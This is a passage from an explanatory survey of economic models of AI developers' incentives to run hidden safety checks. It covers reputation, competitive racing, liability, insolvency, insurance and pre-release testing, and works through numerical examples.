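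The firms in Kranton's model do not coordinate their prices, but some historical trades limited competition. Medieval guilds inspected their members' work and banned practices that buyers could not easily detect, such as putting too much lead in pewter. They also restricted entry and forbade work after nightfall. Kranton accepts that limits on competition can harm customers by raising prices. Such limits can also be illegal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its defence that price competition would lead to unsafe construction.

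### When customers can leave

Hörner reached a more favourable view of competition in *Reputation and Competition*. In his model, effort makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee it, and some firms are inept and never make an effort. If a firm without rivals has a long run of good outcomes, its customers feel sure that it is capable and put any bad outcome down to luck. The firm then stops trying, because failure no longer harms its reputation. Customers can foresee this, so they never believe that the firm will keep making an effort.

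Competition solves the problem because a disappointed customer no longer has to decide whether the firm is bad. She only has to notice that another firm with a clean record charges the same price. In the equilibrium that Hörner studies, customers leave after a single bad outcome, so capable firms keep making an effort. New firms start at a loss, and their prices rise as their record grows. In the basic version of the model, the premium over cost eventually approaches:

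c × [(1 − δ)/δ] ÷ [(a − b)/a]

In this formula, c is the cost of effort, a is the chance of a good outcome with effort, and b is the chance without it. The last term measures how much customers learn from outcomes, so it plays a similar role to φ. For the invented release, a is 99%, b is 95% and the saving is $6m, which gives a required margin of about $16.5m. This is slightly less than $18.2m because, in Hörner's model, successful firms gain the customers who leave unlucky ones. It is still far more than the $6m that customers would support.

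Hörner acknowledges that his result breaks down in the basic model if customers face a cost of switching firms. He also thinks competition is unlikely to help when customers have poor information and firms have only limited and costly control over quality. Another limit is that capable firms lose all their customers if they have bad luck.

Hörner's equilibrium also depends on customers believing that a firm that cuts its price will make no effort, which is the belief Kranton questioned. He defends it by pointing out that any lower price would remove the firm's reason to make an effort, as long as future prices and customer numbers stay the same. But if a discount wins customers who stay, future customer numbers do change, and the belief is harder to defend.

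Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, models how competition can both weaken and strengthen a firm's incentive to keep quality up. A firm keeps quality up if cutting it would save no more than the difference in value between a good reputation and a bad one. Competition reduces the profits of a trusted firm, which makes cutting quality more attractive. But it also reduces the profits of a distrusted firm, because customers can go elsewhere, and a firm with fewer sales saves less by cutting quality. Both of these make cutting quality less attractive, so competition can raise or lower the incentive overall. In one of Bar-Isaac's numerical examples, a firm can credibly promise high quality only if it has between 3 and 23 rivals. He chose the numbers to show that such a pattern is possible, so they can't be used to estimate how many AI developers would be best.

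The invented release can follow the same pattern. So far, a developer that lost its customers' trust lost only the premium for checking. Suppose instead that customers who have an alternative stop buying altogether after a serious flaw. The developer then also loses its ordinary profit on the model, and it runs the check if the profit at stake is at least $18.2m per release.

The customers of a developer without rivals have nowhere else to go, so it has at most the $6m margin at stake and skips the check. A developer with a few rivals and an ordinary profit of $20m has up to $26m at stake, which can be enough to make the check worthwhile. If many rivals push its ordinary profit down to $2m, it has at most $8m at stake and skips the check. A developer that sells several products could have more at stake. Klein and Leffler note that if cheated customers buy less of everything a firm sells,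 cheating on one product can put its profit on all of them at risk.

### Whether the news gets out, and who gets the blame

Kranton and Bar-Isaac both assume that customers learn about quality before they buy again, and Hörner's customers at least see whether the outcome was good. The effect of competition on reputation therefore matters only if customers learn something about skipped checks. If φ is close to zero, no realistic premium is large enough to stop firms from skipping checks, and adding rivals does not help.

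Customers may learn of a skipped check even if the product never fails. An employee might talk to a journalist, or a large customer might insist on seeing the records. In the invented example, a one-in-nine chance of disclosure per release would be just enough to make the check worthwhile, if customers paid the full $12m premium.

Late discovery is much less of a problem than no discovery. Shapiro also considered customers who always learn the truth, but only after a fixed number of periods. If the delay is n releases, a dishonest developer can skip n checks before anyone finds out, and the margin must be at least Δ(1/δⁿ − 1). In the invented example, this minimum is $0.7m for a delay of one release and $2.2m for three, and it exceeds the $6m limit only when the delay reaches seven releases.

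The developer must also care enough about later sales. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the minimum detection probability in the invented example rises from 11% to 25%. A developer might give later sales little weight if it is running out of money, or if it thinks reaching the next breakthrough first matters more than keeping its current customers.

Klein and Leffler describe an extreme case in which everyone knows which sale will be the firm's last. The firm has no reason to supply high quality in that sale, so customers will not pay a premium for it. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the sale before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Reputation can still deter cheating if customers know that the firm will close one day but not when.

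Finally, customers have to blame the right firm. Klein and Leffler point out that if customers cannot tell who made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss, as in Akerlof's used-car market. People who use an AI model inside another company's product may not know which developer supplied it. Even if they do, a failure could come from the model, the software around it or the way someone used it.

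If a skipped check leads to a public scandal 30% of the time, but customers identify the right developer in only a third of those cases, the detection probability is 10%. In the invented example, that is just too low for reputation to give developers enough reason to run the check. If customers blame a careful developer in the other cases, they also weaken its reason to run the check, because it can lose its future profits either way.

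## Models of developers racing each other

So far, the only cost of a check has been the money the developer spends running it. But a check also delays the release, so a rival that skips it can reach customers first. Developers are in a race to the bottom if each cuts its checks because the others may do the same, although all would prefer that none did. Most models of such races leave out customers who cannot see quality. The invented example can include both the race and the hidden quality, which makes it easier to see how they interact.

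### The $10m check as a game between two developers

Suppose two identical developers must each decide whether to run the $10m check. Customers can see which developers run it and pay them the full $12m premium, so the check would leave a developer $6m better off if it caused no delay. Waiting for the result costs $5m in lost sales, which reduces the gain to $1m. A developer that releases first takes $30m of profit from the other. If both release at the same time, neither takes anything.

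| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks | $1m each | Developer −$29m, rival $30m |
| Developer skips | Developer $30m, rival −$29m | $0 each |

Each developer does better by skipping the check, whatever the other does. If the rival checks, skipping earns $30m instead of $1m. If the rival skips, skipping earns nothing, but checking loses $29m. Both therefore skip, which leaves each developer $1m worse off than if both had checked, and third parties $48m worse off.

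The developers could promise each other to check, but the promise would be hard to keep. Even if they competed release after release, and each threatened to stop checking for good once the other skipped, mutual checking would be worth only $10m to each at a δ of 0.9, while skipping once would bring in $30m. The threat would deter skipping only if δ were at least 0.97 and each developer found out whether the other had checked.

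Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe responsible development as a collective action problem of this kind. They expect more cooperation when the shared gain is large, when a firm loses little by cooperating if others don't, and when it gains little by not cooperating if others do. In the invented game, the shared gain is $1m, and that loss and that gain are $29m each.

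They also acknowledge that being first may be worth little. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. If being first were worth less than $1m in the invented game, both developers would check. Even in a race with no finishing line, developers may still feel pressure to stay ahead of one another.

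Now suppose customers cannot see the check and refuse to pay the premium. A developer that checks saves $4m but spends $10m and loses $5m in sales, so each developer is $11m worse off if every developer checks than if none does. Developers that trusted each other completely would agree to skip the check.

| | Customers can see the check | Customers cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Being first is worth $30m | Both skip, though each would gain $1m if both checked | Both skip, and each would lose $11m if both checked |
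| Being first is worth nothing | Both check | Both skip |

Racing and hidden quality are therefore separate problems. An agreement to stop racing does not make the check worthwhile if customers cannot see it. Even a perfect certificate does not help if a developer loses $30m by waiting for it.

### Safety, capability and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

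A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, winning depends mostly on capability, so cutting safety brings little advantage.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level and are equally likely to win. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

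s = μ/(en)

The teams choose full safety if μ is at least en. Otherwise, safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. Armstrong and colleagues also derive the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when each knows every team's capability. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 1.

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
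|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Knowing capabilities raises the risk because teams can then see when cutting safety is to their advantage. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. If Δ now stands for the strongest team's lead, that team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety once the lead exceeds e. But when enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

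More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public knowledge, adding teams makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. But when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, as in the last two columns of the table. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

These results are about what teams know of their rivals' capabilities, so they do not support hiding checks. Teams in the model choose their safety levels without first seeing each other's, and the model has no buyers. It also includes the losses a disaster causes every team but leaves out losses to anyone else.

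*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leading team is ahead by 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 50%. If the winner must give away half its profit, and every firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents, losing is no longer as bad as a disaster. This in effect lowers enmity to 0.625, and the leader raises its safety level to 80%. The promise affects safety only if firms expect the winner to keep it.

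### Releasing early, or waiting to learn from a rival

Competition can also make developers too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product in the first period or wait until the second. A firm that waits runs a beta test, which gives an imperfect signal of whether its product is safe. A firm that releases early wins a larger share of the market, and its release shows the whole market whether the product is safe. Because the two products tend to share flaws, the rival also learns about the safety of its own. The early firm can withdraw an unsafe product in the second period, but by then the product may have caused a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the damage.

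To see how this produces a race, suppose beta tests are perfect, so neither firm needs to release early to learn whether its product is safe. Each product is safe with probability 90%, and releasing early costs a firm $8.5m on average because the product might be unsafe. If both products are safe, the firms share $100m of profit in the second period. They split it equally unless only one firm released early, in which case that firm gets $60m.

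If the products are always either both safe or both unsafe, releasing before the rival has a 90% chance of bringing in an extra $10m, or $9m on average. This is more than the $8.5m cost of releasing early, so both firms release early, split the market equally, and end up $8.5m worse off than if both had waited. If the flaws are independent, both products are safe only 81% of the time. The average gain from releasing first is then $8.1m, which is less than the cost, so both firms wait. Developers that rely on similar AI systems and methods may therefore be more likely to race.

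Shared flaws can also lead to excessive caution. If beta tests are poor, a firm can learn more by watching its rival's release than by running its own test. Each firm may then wait for the other to go first, even though they would earn more in total if both released early. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms race when the chance of an unsafe product is fairly low and wait for their rival when it is higher. When the danger is high enough, neither firm releases early, whether or not they compete.

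Some races result only from expectations. Two firms can have one equilibrium in which both wait and another in which both release early because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Clearer expectations about rivals could prevent such a race, but not the one in the numerical example, where releasing early is the better choice whatever the rival does.

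In this model, buyers and rivals learn whether a product is safe one period after its release. In the invented example, even unchecked releases usually turn out fine, so a developer would learn much less by watching a rival's release and would have less reason to wait for one.

### Slowing down when rivals can see it

A shared danger can give competing firms a reason for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on keeping AI under control, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

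Two firms that always moved at the same pace would weigh the extra profit from racing against the extra danger. Suppose their profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If they slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year and they face no risk. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, they prefer the slower pace whenever that hazard exceeds 5% a year.

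Firms can all prefer joint restraint and still fail to achieve it. The danger depends on the leader, so only a firm that is ahead can reduce it by pausing alone. Any other firm that pauses while its rival keeps racing loses profit without making anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, in which the leader holds back. They find that only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only pacing is when the hazard is high. In between, both are possible. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but a race remains possible even when that progress is close to the firms' top speed.

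In this basic version, each firm always sees the other's capabilities. If new capabilities stay inside a firm for a fixed time before release, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm can secretly race while its rival keeps pace with safety research. The longer this lag, the larger the lead the firm can build before its rival can react. With g at 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead can equal three months of full-speed work.

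An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops developing can never resume, and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. When another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of disaster, for example, each firm would stop if it knew the other would stop too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk starts to outweigh the extra profit, because a firm can stop first, knowing that its rival will see this and follow.

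If firms are very slow to detect a rival's stop, both may race until disaster is certain. If detection is moderately fast, each may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping too. Trust also matters, since a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof. Once detection is fast enough, an early stop becomes possible again.

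Customers appear in these two models only through profits, which depend on capability and not on safety, so applying the models to checks requires some caution. A rival can eventually infer a developer's pace from the AI systems it releases, but cannot tell from them which checks the developer skipped. If firms struggle to reward each other for slowing down, they will probably find it even harder to do so for careful checking.

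### Three labs and a calibrated race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race among three AI labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Reaching the end early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs.

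Slower research leaves more time for safety research, so an extra month can reduce the total hazard. Gan calculates how large the reduction must be before labs accept another month of delay. If one rule sets the same research share for every lab, they accept it for a reduction of r, the monthly discount rate. Labs that choose separately require:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The term Nr arises because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates, and the other term comes from the contest for the prize. In Gan's main calibration, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 50%.

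| | Common rule | Separate choices, speed wins no prize | Separate choices, speed helps win the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reduction needed for another month's delay | 0.25% | 0.75% | 8.3% |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 0.06% | 0.33% | 50% |
| Length of the race | 69 months | 55 months | 18 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 6% | 12% | 75% |

Gan took two of the inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The calibration therefore shows what such a race would imply, but it does not estimate how strongly real labs are racing. Under Gan's direction, an AI system derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code, and he reports that he checked all of its output.

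Gan's estimate of how much the prize matters depends on which change to the model comes first. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. These figures assume a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. At 25%, they fall to 69% and 20%.

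When that probability is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed research share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%. But he argues that the figure in the model should be higher than such general estimates, because the model assumes that labs race at full speed.

If only one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If all labs immediately published everything they learned about improving capability, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish more slowly and less completely.

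Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up, but it could make the race safer. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would also put more into capability research. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

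Labs in this model choose one research share for the whole race, so they cannot respond to what they see rivals doing. Revenue from customers does not affect their choices either. A lab therefore cannot win customers by showing it is careful, and the model cannot show whether an audit that customers trusted would change the lab's incentives.

### When competition rewards safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) treats safety work as a way for a firm to win business from its rivals, whereas in the racing models it helps rivals by slowing the firm down. One provider sells access to a large AI model to several competing firms, which use it to serve their own customers. The provider first chooses how much safety training to give the model and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

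Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Safety training makes such accidents rarer and lowers the agency's costs, so the agency can expand and take sales from its rivals. Because each agency ignores its rivals' lost sales, it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

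The size of this effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how similar their products are, measured by γ between 0 and 1. A fall in one firm's costs is worth more to that firm than to the industry as a whole, by a factor of:

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

With three firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is 1.67. If doubling safety training halves accident costs, each firm then aims for about 29% more safety training than would maximize the industry's profits.

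Adding competitors does not always improve safety, because each firm also sells less and so gains less from lower costs. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to five reduces the level of safety training that each firm aims for by about 17%. The provider may offset this, because its own safety training benefits every firm it supplies.

The result depends above all on who pays for accidents. In Tsoy's model, the firms that use the AI bear the accident costs, as reputational damage or penalties, and safety training does not delay a release. The invented check would also pay for itself under these conditions, as it did when the developer had to compensate its customers in full.

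Tsoy also excludes catastrophes and studies only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce. The model is therefore more useful for a chatbot that gives bad advice than for a faulty safety test that leads to harm for people outside the market.

In Tsoy's model, the provider, which corresponds to a developer of large AI models, may invest too little in safety. It pays nothing for accidents, so it profits from safety only through higher fees, and each firm keeps part of the benefit when negotiating its fee. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider has half the bargaining power, and the usefulness of its safety training to the firms grows with the square root of the amount of training. If the firms also train the model themselves, the provider supplies about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profits. The firms would collectively pay for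 more, but each negotiates separately.

Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower their fees without changing how much they invest in safety. However, no provider in Tsoy's model gains by releasing first, so this result does not contradict the racing models.

The model also assumes that the firms know before they negotiate how much safety training the provider has done, so the provider earns a higher fee for a safer AI system. If the firms could not tell, the provider would have no reason to pay for safety training.

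## Models of liability, insolvency and the shared benefits of checking

The firms in Tsoy's model pay for safety training because accidents cost them money. Courts can give a developer the same incentive by making it compensate those it harms, such as a bank or a hospital.

In the invented example, the $10m check saves the developer $4m in expected losses and saves customers and third parties $36m. Let q be the share of other people's losses that the developer expects to pay. If customers pay no premium for the check, the developer runs it when:

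4 + 36q ≥ 10

This means q must be at least one sixth. This small share is enough because the check prevents losses worth four times its cost. If the check cost $30m, it would still benefit society, but q would have to be at least 72%.

### What a court has to see

Under strict liability, a developer pays whenever its product causes harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets due care at the level that minimises the cost of care plus expected losses. By that standard, skipping a $10m check that would prevent $40m in losses is negligent.

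The table shows the developer's expected costs if every victim sues successfully whenever the rule allows it.

| Rule | Cost if it skips the check | Cost if it runs the check | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $5m | $11m | −$6m |
| Strict liability | $50m | $20m | $30m |
| Negligence, and the court can see the check | $50m | $11m | $39m |

Negligence gives a developer a stronger incentive to run the check than strict liability does. Under negligence, a developer that runs the check owes nothing even if a flaw slips through, whereas under strict liability the check only reduces its chance of having to pay damages.

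This advantage disappears if the court cannot tell whether the developer ran the check. Suppose that after a flaw causes harm, a court finds the developer negligent with probability a if it skipped the check and b if it ran it. The developer runs the check if:

45a − 9b ≥ 6

If a court cannot tell the two apart, it reaches the same verdict equally often in both cases, so a equals b. The condition then becomes a ≥ 1/6, the same condition as under strict liability with q equal to a.

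The outcome now depends on who bears the burden of proof. If victims must prove negligence and the developer holds all the evidence, a may be close to zero, in which case the developer skips the check. If the developer must prove that it was careful but cannot, it nearly always pays damages, as under strict liability. That rule would also give the developer a reason to keep good records of its checks, because convincing records would lower b.

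The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, cites the difficulty of proof in arguing for a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, accepts that strict liability might reduce risk where negligence is hard to prove. But he warns that it could also greatly increase what people pay to insure against injury, leaving them worse off if the increase exceeded the value of the added safety.

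### From full liability to one sixth

Even under strict liability, a developer rarely expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Several ordinary obstacles can together bring q below one sixth.

Customers bear $300m of the $900m that a flaw costs other people. If the developer's contracts disclaim responsibility for these losses, q falls to 67%. According to the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers routinely use contracts to pass liability on to the businesses that build on their models. Such a contract cannot take away a stranger's right to sue, but it can require the customer to reimburse the developer for whatever the stranger wins.

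The remaining victims must show that the flaw caused their loss. A hospital whose computers were knocked out by an attack would have to trace the attack to a particular AI model and show that the attackers would have failed without it. If victims manage this half the time, q falls to 33%.

Lawsuits also take years. If the developer pays five years later and discounts future costs at 10% a year, q falls to about 21%, unless the court adds interest. Finally, some losses are too small to sue over. If a flaw costs a million people $600 each, few will hire a lawyer, although a group lawsuit may help. If a quarter of the remaining losses go unclaimed, q falls to just below 16%, and the developer skips the check. None of the four obstacles alone would have led the developer to skip it.

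### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), questioned whether lawsuits over defective products do enough good to justify their expense. Makers of widely sold products already lose customers when their products hurt people, and regulators already set safety standards, so lawsuits may add little safety. Many victims also have insurance that would compensate them anyway. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that for each dollar a victim receives, roughly another dollar goes to legal and administrative expenses.

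Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence was too thin to support so broad a conclusion. They also objected to judging the law only by its effects on safety and insurance, because it gives injured people a right to hold accountable the company that wronged them.

The economic side of this dispute depends heavily on whether buyers can see quality. Suppose strict liability applies in full and each dollar of compensation involves a dollar of legal costs. A developer that runs the $10m check still faces $9m of expected damages, so expected legal costs are another $9m. If customers can see the check and no developer gains by releasing first, customers pay a premium for it and the developer runs it even without liability. Liability then adds $9m of legal costs without improving safety, as Polinsky and Shavell feared.

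If customers cannot see the check, the developer runs it only because of liability. Society gains $30m from the check and spends $9m on legal costs, a net gain of $21m. Polinsky and Shavell accepted that the case for liability is stronger where market forces and regulation are weak. Hidden checks fit that description, especially when the victims are people who never chose the product.

### A disaster too large to pay for

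Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Shavell calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm just like one that causes $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose a developer's new model has a 0.05% chance of contributing to a disaster that does $1,000bn of harm. A $10m check would cut that chance to 0.01%. Society would save $400m in expectation, or 40 times the cost of the check. But if the developer has only $20bn to lose, the check saves it only $8m in expectation, so it skips the check, even under strict liability and even if every victim can prove the cause.

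| What the developer can lose | Saving from the check under strict liability | Saving under negligence, if the court can see the check |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $4m | $5m |
| $22bn | $8.8m | $11m |
| $25bn | $10m | $12.5m |
| $100bn | $40m | $50m |

A developer with $22bn would run the check under negligence but skip it under strict liability. This illustrates Shavell's finding that negligence can produce efficient care from firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Under strict liability, firms with very few assets take no care, and among firms with more, care rises gradually with assets.

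The ranking of the two rules is not settled. Shavell treats care as effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money. The distinction matters partly because money a firm spends on care is no longer available to victims if the firm goes bankrupt, so victims in effect bear part of the cost. In the invented disaster, this effect is worth only about $1,000 to the developer, far too little to change the table.

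For hidden checks, strict liability works only if the developer has enough to lose. Negligence can work with a somewhat poorer developer, but it requires the court to see the check, which strict liability does not. Under either rule, even a $100bn developer would spend no more than $50m on a check worth $400m to society.

Insolvency also distorts the decision to release. Even with the check, the model carries $100m of expected harm. The developer counts only $2m of this, so it would release the model for a $50m profit even if nobody else benefited. Shavell gives a similar example, in which an electricity company with $100m in assets builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

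### Insurance, minimum assets and shared liability

A developer with $20bn has little reason to insure against the disaster. If it skipped the check, fair insurance for the full $1,000bn would cost $500m, and $490m of that would cover damages the developer could not pay itself. In Shavell's model, firms that care only about average profit never buy such insurance voluntarily.

If the law required full insurance and insurers could see whether the developer ran the check, running it would cut the premium from $500m to $100m. The developer would spend $10m to save $400m. But if insurers could not see the check, the premium would be the same either way, and a fully insured developer would have no financial reason to run it. A developer with $100bn of its own money at stake would then skip a check it would have run without insurance.

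Insurers face the same hidden-quality problem as customers, but an insurer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake can afford to send inspectors, which a single customer cannot do.

The insurer must also be able to pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle extreme AI risks and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Partial cover can still be useful. If the insurer can see the check, just over $25bn of cover lowers the premium by more than the check costs.

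Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. In the invented disaster, a minimum of $25bn would be enough for the check to pay for itself under strict liability, but it would exclude every developer with less, including careful ones. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, finds that asset minimums and compulsory insurance can each improve safety, but that both may keep out some firms that ought to operate. He describes a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of losses but causes only about $100,000 on average. A $2m minimum would exclude owners who could easily pay for the average harm.

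A proposal published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one company could not pay. If five developers with $20bn each shared liability, they would have a total of $100bn at stake. The developer deciding whether to check would still save only $8m, so sharing liability would not directly change its decision. But the check would save the other four a total of $32m, so they would have a reason to insist on it or help pay for it. This would work only if rivals had some power to inspect one another. Shavell makes a similar point about extending liability to parent companies and employers.

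### Penalties and rules set in advance

Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, can make up for cases that never reach court. If victims win compensation for only one loss in ten, tenfold damages restore the developer's incentive. In the ordinary example, the developer would pay up to $9bn, which it could afford if it had $20bn. In the disaster, the developer would already lose everything, so a larger award would not deter it further.

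Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024) models AI products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can cause both ordinary accidents and extreme harm too large for firms to be held fully liable. It finds that making firms pay more than the harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society by discouraging them from giving AI too much autonomy, even if they do less research. The later version in *The Economic Journal* adds that liability cannot produce a fully efficient result when firms also choose how much research to devote to reducing the extreme risk, and that regulation limiting this risk can do better.

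A regulator could order the developer to run the check before release, whatever its assets. Shavell points out that such an order is only as good as the regulator's knowledge of the right precautions. The order also leaves the developer with too much reason to release risky models, because a developer that complies does not pay for the harm that remains. Criminal penalties can deter managers whose company could not pay the damages, but prison is costly for society.

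### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, compares charges for harm with tests before release. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone immediately, or first test it on a limited number of users and then release or withdraw it. Developers may also believe that their systems are safer than the public thinks.

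Suppose each licence is worth $200 to its buyer but harms the developer and each of 99 households equally. Immediate release benefits society only if the expected harm to each of these 100 parties is at most $2. The developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases immediately if it expects that harm to be at most $200.

Making the developer pay for the actual harm would solve this if everyone agreed about the risk. But suppose society expects $500 of harm and the developer expects only $100. The developer still releases, because it expects to pay less than the $200 it earns. The regulator could correct for this with an upfront tax, but it would have to know what the developer really believed. More optimistic developers would pay more tax, so the developer would pretend to be pessimistic.

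Under the model's best policy, the regulator requires a test when society's uncertainty about harm is high, limits the number of users in it, and then approves or forbids wider release. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. The policy also works when developers cannot pay more than their sales revenue, whereas charges imposed after harm occurs fail in that case.

This conclusion has changed over time. In the December 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if damages could not exceed revenue. Regulatory approval alone did not come close, because developers also chose how novel to make their systems and still made them too risky.

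The cap on damages caused little trouble after the test because the test revealed the exact harm. If damages would have taken all of the developer's revenue, the developer withdrew the system, because it would have earned nothing and still suffered its own share of the harm. If damages were below the cap, it paid them in full.

In September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues modeled tests that could leave some uncertainty and developers who could disagree with society about the risks. They recommended testing and approval but warned that developers might still choose the wrong level of novelty. In March 2025, they removed the choice of novelty from the model, and testing with approval then produced the best outcome, as it does in the 2026 version.

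The stronger result therefore comes partly from a narrower model. A developer that decides how far to rely on automated research is choosing how much risk to create, so its situation is closer to the earlier versions. Everyone in the 2026 model also sees the test results, so the policy suits tests that a regulator can observe. A regulator would struggle to tell how carefully an expert had read a report.

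### When several developers need the same check

Developers often rely on the same published methods and software, so one developer's check can protect its rivals. Suppose five developers use the same training method, and replicating the original result would cost $10m and save each of them $4m. The replication is worth $20m to them together, but none would pay for it alone.

Even if liability makes the replication worthwhile for a single developer, it may not get done. If q is one third, the replication saves each developer $16m (4 + 36q, in millions). Any of them would pay the $10m if it knew that nobody else would, but each would rather let a rival pay and read the published result.

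Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n developers decide independently, the check costs c and each developer gains b from it. If all of them follow the same strategy, each runs the check with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between checking and waiting. The chance that nobody checks is then:

(c/b)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>

Suppose a check costs $10m and is worth $16m to every developer, whoever pays for it. In the symmetric equilibrium of this volunteer's dilemma, the chance that nobody checks is 39% with two developers and 56% with five. Five developers could avoid the problem by splitting the cost at $2m each.

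Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that society should treat the tools and data needed for verification as public goods. In their model, the cost of producing work with AI falls rapidly, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time. Suppose a team produces ten results a week and its reviewers have time to check all ten. If AI systems raise its output to 100, the reviewers can check only a tenth of the results.

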